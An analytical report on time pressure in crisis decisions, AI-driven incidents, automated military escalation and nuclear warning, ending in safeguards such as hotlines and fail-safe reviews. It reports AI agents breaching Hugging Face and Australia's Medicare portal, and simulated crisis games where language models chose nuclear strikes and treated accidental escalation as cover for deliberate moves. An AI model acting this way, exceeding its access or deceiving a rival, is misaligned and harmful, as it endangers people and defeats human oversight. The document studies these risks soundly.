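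Clayton said on the day of the NSA outage that it was neither a cyberattack nor the work of a state. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Clayton blamed the patching of software weaknesses, and the network was apparently working again by November 20, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

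These officials publicly rejected the worst-case reading within hours, in wartime. It is harder to say whether this was good judgment. Clayton told one interviewer he was only "fairly confident", and a wartime government has reasons to sound calm. But Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, independently thought the NSA outage looked like a failed update.

AI may still have contributed to the alarm. Senator Mark Warner, who otherwise agreed with Clayton, said that AI was finding weaknesses in so many systems that companies and agencies had to patch them at once, which put great strain on old systems. If he is right, AI can produce ambiguous events without attacking anything. Several such events together would increase time pressure even if none was urgent on its own, because leaders would need more time to make sense of them all.

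### Does speed shorten the decision window?

A fast incident can be over before anyone knows about it. In that case, no leader, however calm or quick, could have stopped it. Leaders must still decide how to respond, but the speed of the intrusion hardly matters to that decision. Albanese, for example, could have made the same call to Altman a week later with much the same effect.

Technicians are usually the ones who need to act at machine speed, and they can often act without knowing the source. Hugging Face removed its intruder a week before learning whose it was. Services Australia knew the source, but would have taken its website offline in any case. Leaders need to know the source for other decisions, such as whether to accuse a government, impose sanctions or retaliate. In these cases, AI has so far widened the gap between the event and learning its cause by speeding up the event, but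 it has not obviously made leaders decide sooner.

This is only partly reassuring. If leaders face a deadline for some other reason, slow attribution means they will reach it without knowing what caused the incident, as Clinton might have done in 1998. The public record also overrepresents incidents that ended quietly enough for companies and officials to discuss. Governments may have faced more urgent ones in secret.

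### What would create a real deadline

Continuing or spreading harm creates a deadline because every hour of delay adds to the damage. The head of government faces that deadline only when stopping the harm requires a step that technicians have no authority to take, such as closing a national payment system or persuading another government to shut down computers on its territory. In the second case, attribution also becomes urgent because the leader has to know which government to call.

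An intrusion into military systems can also force leaders to decide early if it threatens their state's ability to defend itself. A government that fears losing its warning radars or supply network may think it must act while it still can. The risk is greatest when fighting already seems likely, and it could grow if automated weapons begin reacting to one another.

Publicly accusing a rival creates another kind of time pressure. The government's own legislators then expect action, the rival may retaliate or make threats, and withdrawing the charge is embarrassing. A government usually has some control over when this pressure begins. In the spy agency case, anonymous sources told the press that China was suspected, but the government had made no formal accusation by late November. Investigators were therefore still free to change their minds, although the leak made it harder to wait in silence,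 as Kennedy's advisers did for six days in 1962.

Other pressures mostly make leaders feel that time is short without setting a real deadline. An intruder's speed can do this after the intrusion has ended, as can a reporter's questions or a run of coincidental failures. If a government wants to tell its citizens about an incident before a company publishes, it has a real deadline for telling them, but not for deciding whom to punish. Leaders in a busy office can easily confuse the two, and Janis and Mann's theory implies that falsely believing time is running out is enough to produce hypervigilance.

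### Did any of these incidents become a crisis between states?

None of these incidents had visibly become a crisis by late November 2026 under Brecher's definition, which requires leaders to think fighting is likely. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, and they investigated the breach together. Australia's dispute was with a company, and Albanese took it up with the chief executive. The breach at the spy agencies came closest because investigators suspected a rival power, but officials said it had not disrupted any critical capabilities.

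In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought that the attack would have been an international crisis if the agent had been a Chinese company's model. The US government would have found it harder to believe that the attack was an accident. Hugging Face's chief executive quickly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, but a Chinese company offering the same explanation could not have counted on the same trust.

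The American response in November is some evidence against Schneier's prediction, because even a suspected Chinese intrusion into a CIA system had not led to an open confrontation. But governments have long practice in letting one another's spying pass, and much less in dealing with an AI agent that causes damage nobody ordered. If a rival said its agent had acted without orders, a government would have no quick way to check.

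## Would automated military systems shorten the time to decide or lengthen it?

Automated military systems can both shorten and lengthen the time leaders have to decide, because they affect several separate parts of that time. When an AI agent breaks into a network, leaders usually decide what to do afterward, but weapons that react by themselves could change the situation while leaders are still deciding. This is called automated escalation, in which machines raise the level of conflict by reacting to events or to one another before people intervene. The same technology could also give leaders more time by detecting an attack sooner or checking a warning faster.

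### Where the minutes go

A leader can think only in the part of the decision window that staff have not already used:

D = W − (v + b + o),

where D is the time left for the decision, W is the decision window, v is the time officers need to verify the event, b is the time they need to reach and brief the leader, and o is the time they need to prepare options.

Suppose a warning center detects a missile 25 minutes before a response would come too late. Officers take six minutes to check the warning, four to reach and brief the president, and three to prepare options, which leaves her 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the check to two minutes and the preparation to one, she has 18.

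She could lose the extra six minutes to her own generals or to a rival. Her generals might argue that a faster staff can meet an earlier deadline, and that launching ten minutes sooner would save more missiles. If she agreed, she would have eight minutes, fewer than before her government bought the software. A rival can also reduce her time by shortening W with a weapon that is harder to detect.

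Commanders in conventional war seem to have used much of the time that automation saved them to act faster. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). American and Israeli forces used AI to track hundreds of thousands of moving objects and select targets. The total doesn't show how many strikes they would have made without AI, but it hardly suggests that they deliberated longer over each one. A president considering a single irreversible act has more reason to use the extra time to think.

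### Machines that react to one another

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a textbook about flies on sale at Amazon for millions of dollars. Two booksellers were using software that reset their prices each day, one to 0.9983 times the other's price and the other to 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless against a human competitor, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 a day, or tenfold every ten days, until it reached nearly $24 million.

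The same arithmetic applies to any two systems that respond to each other. If one side responds to each step with a step *a* times as large, and the other with a step *b* times as large, each round multiplies the size of the steps by *ab*. The steps grow if *ab* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. This is true at any speed, but faster rounds leave people less time to notice. In July 1914, governments also responded to one another's steps, but each round took hours or days. If the booksellers' programs had changed their prices every second, the price would have grown tenfold in ten seconds.

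The stock market crash of May 6, 2010 involved a more complicated loop of this kind. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, at 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

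At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied and then recovered. The pause did not cover individual shares, and over the next few minutes some traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Most were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced five-minute halts for any major share whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

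Nobody could have deliberated much during the five-second pause, but it helped by breaking the loop and giving buyers' orders time to arrive. Researchers still disagree about what started the crash. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-speed firms made it worse but did not cause it. A London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.

No one can halt two opposing armed forces at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading programs, and no one can cancel a missile strike afterward. But most automatic weapons are less likely than trading programs to start a loop in which each side's system reacts to the other's. A ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile ends that exchange of fire and provokes almost no further response. The danger comes from systems that fire back at the launcher, or that move forces forward because the other side has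 moved.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explored this danger in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players managed an imagined confrontation in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give them. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed the settings to show resolve, as a government might by putting troops on alert. This adds risk, because a setting chosen to impress a rival also removes the people who could hold fire.

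Wong and colleagues called their study exploratory. It was a single game with no comparison between fast and slow forces, so it can show how unintended escalation might happen, but not how often.

### Fear of a faster rival

Governments may give machines more freedom because they expect a rival to do so. A navy that believes enemy drones will attack within seconds may conclude that its officers cannot approve each response in time, and let its own drones fire without approval. The rival may notice and do the same for the same reason. Both sides might have preferred to keep people in control, just as governments in 1914 might have preferred to wait if they had trusted their rivals to wait.

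A government may believe that a rival's automated systems are faster than they are. AI Frontiers points out that a government can count a rival's ships and missiles but has no good way to judge how well its military AI would perform in battle. During the Cold War, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Similar errors about AI could persuade a government to remove human checks to match a rival system that does not exist.

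A government might also delegate decisions to machines to make its threats more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This is Schelling's tactic of leaving the rival the last chance to avoid war, with a machine in place of a stubborn leader.

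AI Frontiers argues that any government is unlikely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch because leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power than elected ones. China reserves the authority to launch for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, and American law calls for keeping a human in the loop. Researchers who studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. Published requests are weak evidence about secret programs, but this finding is consistent with the argument about leaders' motives.

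The Soviet Union, however, delegated more than one would expect from this argument. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to surviving missiles if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership. Leaders had to activate it first, and according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), a few officers in a bunker had the final decision on whether to launch.

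Perimeter also shows how automation could lengthen the time to decide. Leaders have less reason to launch on an unverified warning if they know that their forces will retaliate even after the leaders themselves are killed. In the formula for acting on an alarm, the system reduces L, the loss from not responding at once, so leaders need to be more certain of an attack before launching makes sense. However, once leaders have activated the system, it creates a new way for a war to start by mistake.

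AI Frontiers describes boost-glide missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors and defenses, as a more immediate threat. It says they could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Whether they would depends on how the targeted government detects them. The physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated in 2020 that existing infrared satellites could detect such missiles for most of their flight, and that the missiles would cross intercontinental distances more slowly than ballistic missiles on low trajectories. The loss of time would therefore be greatest for a government that relies on ground radar, which cannot detect a low-flying missile until it is fairly close.

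### More reports than anyone can check

Overload can be defined simply as having more reports than the staff have time to check, though Holsti had no numerical definition for the ministries of 1914. An officer who needs two minutes per report can check seven in 15 minutes. If software flags 60 possible threats in that time, the center needs nine officers or must leave some reports unchecked.

More officers can share the checking, but a president still has to take in the result alone. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) list this flood of information among the ways present AI systems could help cause a nuclear war. They also expect AI to amplify the blind spots in people's thinking and speed up spirals of escalation.

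AI can also save the president reading time by sorting and summarizing the many reports she receives. But she can then no longer see, for example, that five of the six reports behind a confidently worded sentence came from the same radar. She has to either trust the summary or use some of her limited time to ask what it left out.

### Trusting a machine when time is short

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends, or to overlook what it fails to report, when other available information shows that it is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report a problem, students with the aid noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with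 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

Stephen Rice and David Keller reported in 2009 that people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. This can be sensible. If a machine identifies aircraft correctly 95% of the time and a hurried officer only 80%, the officer will usually do better by accepting the machine's answer. But average accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, as it is with a nuclear warning.

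How much people know about AI also affects how much they rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer and could change it after advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most.

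A minister who has had two briefings on AI and uses a chatbot may well belong to the middle group, but this is a guess, because the participants were members of the public. They were also in no danger, and the experiment was not designed to test whether a tighter deadline increases reliance on AI.

The U.S. Army planned for such reliance with its Patriot air defense system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Army trained them this way because a heavy missile attack would leave no time to debate each target. But Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so operators needed to question the software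 more often than their training had prepared them to.

In the spring of 2026, American forces received a report that a Chinese ship in Middle Eastern waters was secretly carrying nuclear weapon components, and armed troops took off to board it. A few minutes before the operation was due to start, officials looking for further confirmation discovered that an AI model had invented the information. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the model, which apparently combined secret intercepts with material from the internet. One person familiar with the matter said the mistake could have led to war with China. CNN reported the episode on September 18, according to *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた…このままでは｢デジタル核兵器｣の開発競争が始まりかねない*, an article from the Japanese business publisher Toyo Keizai.

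Toyo Keizai presents the case both as a success for human control and as a sign of how vulnerable that control is. The officials had time to check because a cargo ship is slow and a few hours' delay would have done little harm. If the false report had been about an approaching missile, the same careful officials might not have finished their check in time.

### How AI could add time

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes how AI could help officers assess a nuclear warning. Software could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, and look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. In the formula, all three would reduce v, the time needed for verification. Early detection of preparations for an attack would increase W.

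Judging by past false alarms, these methods would help in some cases but not others. Software that looks for faults might well have caught the faulty chip of 1980, and a comparison with known missiles might have identified the sunlit clouds of 1983. Neither would probably have helped in 1979, when the false data came from a realistic exercise. An AI system that combines the data from every sensor before an officer sees any of it may even remove the independent sources that officers used to dismiss the 1979 alarm.

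Agahi also distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. In a calm period, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, about 99% of its alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, about 91% would be real. An officer who gives the president only the 99% detection rate has not told her how likely the alarm is to be real, which is what she most needs to know.

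Preparing options faster also has a drawback. An AI system could produce a dozen detailed military plans in the time that staff now need for one. That would help a leader who would otherwise see only one plan. But if diplomats still need an hour to reach the other side, the military plans will be ready long before the peaceful ones. The leader may then choose among strikes because those are the options her staff has ready.

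### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI adviser might also change its recommendation when told that time is short. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

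On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

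Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had an announced deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Enforced deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of the highest level it reached in each game | 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | 900, between threatening cities (850) and preparing to strike them (950) |
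| Average level of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In one game, the models competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. Its recorded reasoning included the words "there is no future turn to recover", and it chose a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

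The average action of the other two models hardly changed. Claude's rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. The result therefore shows that one model's restraint could disappear when its instructions mentioned a deadline, but not that AI models in general escalate when time is short.

Even for GPT-5.2, the deadline may not have been the cause. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, including one where the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and another where it was trying to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline. That would be a much closer comparison, but he lists only alliance and power-transition scenarios among the open-ended games. A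 convincing test would run the same scenario many times and change only the deadline.

Newspapers emphasized the finding that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of games, usually against a military target. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, which a random accident then raised. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

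Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with threats and alerts, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of creating a deliberate "accident" by replacing the action with a more extreme one. The program told only that model that the escalation was unintended. It looked deliberate to the opponent, though the first model could explain it in a public statement. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

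Some models treated their own accidents as opportunities. Claude reasoned that an accident the opponent did not know about might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the opponent might see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might make the opponent think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. A human leader might think of this too, but in the missile crisis both leaders also worried about incidents that neither had ordered. Payne's rules gave an opponent no independent way to confirm that an escalation was accidental, so we cannot tell from the games whether a model would give a rival the benefit of the doubt if it could check.

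### A deadline without stress

The games did not measure anxiety or fear, so they can't show whether GPT-5.2's change of behavior was panic. At one point its output included a warning that time pressure could bias its assessments "toward worst-case interpretations". But the model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many descriptions of frightened leaders, so it could produce such a sentence without being in any comparable state.

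The model was not short of time either. Payne measured the deadline in turns, and the model went through the same steps of assessment, prediction and choice on the last turn as on the first. The deadline changed what the model could gain by waiting. A side that was behind on the final turn was certain to lose if it held back, and the game ended before it could face any later consequences of a nuclear strike. A perfectly calm player might also choose to strike. Human leaders under a deadline may feel the same incentive, but they also have less time to think and may be afraid.

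The games are better evidence about what an AI adviser might recommend. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders short of time fall back on quick, emotional judgment, and that handing the decision to AI would not help because AI only repeats human errors on a larger scale. Payne's results suggest it might also make different errors. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet these models treated tactical nuclear weapons as an ordinary means of pressure. Payne suggests they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. If so, a leader who replaced human advisers with AI would lose the restraint that fear provides.

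Payne cites similar results from a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Payne expected this and asked for the games to be repeated with each new generation to see which patterns last. Until researchers do that, a government should not assume that a newer model shares GPT-5.2's weakness or that its developer has fixed it.

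### What militaries use in 2026

The public record shows much more use of AI in conventional operations than in nuclear ones. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers both opportunities and risks. They now think that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon than other uses (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026). Work continues on some nuclear uses, such as protecting communications from cyberattack, but the Pentagon has concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

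American early-warning systems already automate some of the work of detecting and tracking possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other data to find threats analysts might miss. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Outsiders can learn from such announcements what the military wants, but much less about what operators use or how well it works, and other nuclear powers publish even less.

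During the Iran war, a strike on February 28 hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites it as an example of what can happen when a military relies on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence. If the intelligence was already wrong when the software received it, AI did not necessarily make the original mistake, but by shortening the targeting process it may have left people less time to notice it.

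These writers disagree less about the technology than about where the main danger lies. AI Frontiers argues that worrying about machines launching nuclear weapons is a distraction, and that the greater danger is leaders making the decision themselves after machines have misinformed or hurried them. Slovic and Lin describe much the same danger. McDermott adds that rulers who surround themselves with loyalists are the least likely to hear that a system is unreliable. She would use AI mainly before a crisis, when errors do no harm and nobody needs an answer within minutes, to help leaders practice in simulations.

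Agahi is more hopeful about using AI during the warning, provided that it supports human judgment rather than replacing it. That condition is hard to meet when time is short, because a president with full authority to reject a machine's assessment may not have time to find out whether she should. Faster software that gives her six more minutes will improve her judgment only if her government has decided in advance to let her use them.

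## What gives leaders more time or better judgment under pressure?

Governments can give leaders more time, help them use it better, or settle some questions before a crisis begins. Howard Shapiro and Marcia Gilbert looked for ways to do all three in *Crisis Management* (1975), a review of more than 100 psychological and sociological studies for the Pentagon's research agency. They judged 15 groups of findings solid enough to act on, though their standard was lenient. Two sound studies were enough, and a finding untested on real decisions could pass if it seemed intuitively to apply. Their main recommendations included recognizing a crisis early and doing everything possible to delay the decision.

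### Forces and launch procedures

Missile submarines at sea let a president retaliate days after an attack, so she loses little by waiting to see whether a warning is real. Holsti's study of the 1914 crisis suggests that this ability to wait helps only if leaders trust it, and launch procedures can undermine that trust. The United States also has about 400 land-based missiles, which it could launch on warning, before incoming warheads destroy them. As long as planners treat launch on warning as a serious option, the president has only minutes to decide, even with submarines at sea.

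In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching missiles under attack, because a surprise disarming strike was so unlikely. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country did not depend on launching under attack for a credible response. But the option remains, so an officer can still warn a president that she will lose the missiles if she hesitates.

A government can go further and make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 older missiles due for retirement, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar steps. A crew can't fire a missile within minutes of a false alarm if the missile takes hours to prepare, though nobody can show that these steps prevented a war. The main objection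 is that both sides might rush to restore their forces in a crisis, and putting the warheads back could look like preparation for an attack, much as mobilization did in 1914.

Slovic and colleagues propose a simpler change: printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options, alongside non-nuclear responses and ways to signal restraint. Weiner's survey experiment supports this. Slovic and colleagues also want checklists, independent challenges and deliberate "friction" to slow the decision down. These steps use up some of the little time available to decide, so a president trying to launch before the warheads land will probably skip them.

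### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In 1963 the two governments opened a direct link between Moscow and Washington. It carried typed text, partly because speech is easier to misunderstand, especially through an interpreter.

Both the value and the danger of the hotline between Washington and Moscow became clear in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Without that message, the Soviet government might have taken the aircraft for an American intervention. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

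A hotline is useless if one side will not answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has also suspended regular talks in protest. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea and in the air stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024.

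Military contacts were more frequent in the autumn of 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and the maritime talks took place in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officers who have met may find it easier to talk in an emergency, but the suspension in 2022 suggests that their governments may stop them from talking when relations are worst.

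### A channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Officials had already held a first exchange on AI during trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

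On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met on November 19, with modest results. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without a person taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's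 *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By late November, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had held a separate session or that the incident channel was working.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that for a channel between the United States and China to work, each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to do this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

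Neither the American nor the Chinese government yet has a reliable supply of AI incident reports. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. OpenAI recorded its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal four weeks before telling the Australian government. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing in those weeks unless OpenAI had first told Washington.

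Even a prompt message would not settle whether an incident was an accident. Beijing would have more reason to believe an admission that came with technical records to compare with its own investigators' findings, but companies and security agencies will be reluctant to hand them over. Triolo expected that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

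### Human control and fail-safe reviews

The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions than the November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is less clear, though, because it leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, as Centrum.cz noted in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

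An officer with ten seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation would satisfy a loose reading of the Shenzhen understanding. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or when AI has left them so little time that they must rely on it to keep up.

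She recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically look for weaknesses in nuclear weapons and related systems that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Because these reviews find problems in peacetime, they don't take up any of the time a president has to decide in a crisis. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021. A review could check whether satellite and radar warnings still reach officers separately, which allowed them to dismiss the false alarm of 1979.

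AI makes these reviews harder. Williams notes that earlier reviewers could assume systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. If developers update a model every few months, a review may soon describe a version no longer in use. Governments also keep the results secret, so a rival cannot tell whether a review has made anyone safer.

### Advisers who disagree

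George suggested listing the tasks that any sound decision process requires and making one official responsible for checking that someone does them. The list could resemble Janis and Mann's criteria for vigilant decision-making. If the group has discussed only one option by noon, the official can ask for another without having to judge whether the cause is fear, haste or rivalry between departments.

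George had earlier recommended what he called multiple advocacy, in which advisers who really disagree argue their cases in front of the leader. The official in charge makes sure each adviser has enough staff, information and access, and looks for someone to defend any option that has no supporter. The method requires enough time for the argument and a leader who will listen. Kennedy's advisers had six days, but a president facing a missile warning would have to rely on arguments her advisers had already had.

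George doubted that a devil's advocate, an adviser assigned to argue against the favored option, could serve the same purpose. Colleagues who know he is playing a part can ignore him, and the leader can still claim to have heard the other side. Under President Johnson, officials came to treat George Ball's objections to the Vietnam War as this kind of routine, although Ball sincerely held them.

Experiments support George's doubts. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did. But Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments concluded that a devil's advocate was still better than an unchallenged expert, so a leader whose advisers all agree has some reason to appoint one.

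Shapiro and Gilbert also found that established groups handled crisis tasks better than groups assembled for the occasion. People who know one another spend less time working out who does what. But they may also be more reluctant to disagree, a danger Janis called groupthink. A leader could keep a regular team and bring in one or two outsiders to question its main assumption, though Shapiro and Gilbert found too little evidence to say which structure works best.

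### Rest and medical support

George left out sleep loss and medication because he lacked the specialist knowledge to assess them. In 1999 the sleep researchers Yvonne Harrison and James Horne kept ten people awake for 36 hours and had them play a business game in which market conditions changed. Without sleep, the players kept using strategies that had stopped working and struggled to grasp new developments, yet they did as well as usual on a test of critical reasoning. A tired adviser may therefore still argue well but fail to notice that the situation has changed.

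A government can reduce this risk by organizing its advisers in shifts, with deputies who have read the same reports. But officials may forget to pass something on at a handover, and senior people hate to leave the room during a crisis. Shifts also help little if the first decision is due within minutes of a call at night.

Illness is harder to manage. James Forrestal, the first American secretary of defense, became severely mentally ill while in office. George cites research suggesting that officials tend to work around a sick colleague, which limits the damage because most important decisions involve several people. That protection is weakest when a president alone can order a nuclear launch. During the Suez crisis, Eden was taking a drug that combined a stimulant and a sedative. His doctors owed him confidentiality, so a government that wants warning of such problems needs to agree in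 advance on whom a leader's doctor may tell.

### Training under stress

Stress-exposure training usually has three stages. People first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then practice the necessary skills in calm conditions, and finally use those skills while trainers add noise, time pressure or other stressors.

In 1996 Teri Saunders, James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas pooled 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants. Training correlated with lower anxiety about performing (0.51), lower anxiety at the time (0.37) and better performance (0.30). The correlation with performance corresponds to a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained person would do better than about 73% of untrained people.

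In 2001, Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that Navy trainees kept the benefit of their training when they faced a new stressor or a new task. In 2021, William Low and colleagues pooled 14 studies of athletes and police officers. After excluding one unusually strong result, they found that practicing under pressure improved performance under pressure by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

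The trainees mostly practiced tasks in which success was easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether a president judged a rival's intentions well, and a calmer leader may still trust a false report. The training is therefore easier to recommend for the officers who check a warning than for the leader who receives it.

Leaders can still benefit from rehearsing the procedure, because someone who already knows what the options mean needs a shorter briefing. Slovic and colleagues also recommend training leaders to weigh enormous consequences against one another before a crisis. But busy leaders often send a substitute to exercises. In a large American nuclear exercise in 1982, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Ronald Reagan watched.

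### Plans and evidence thresholds

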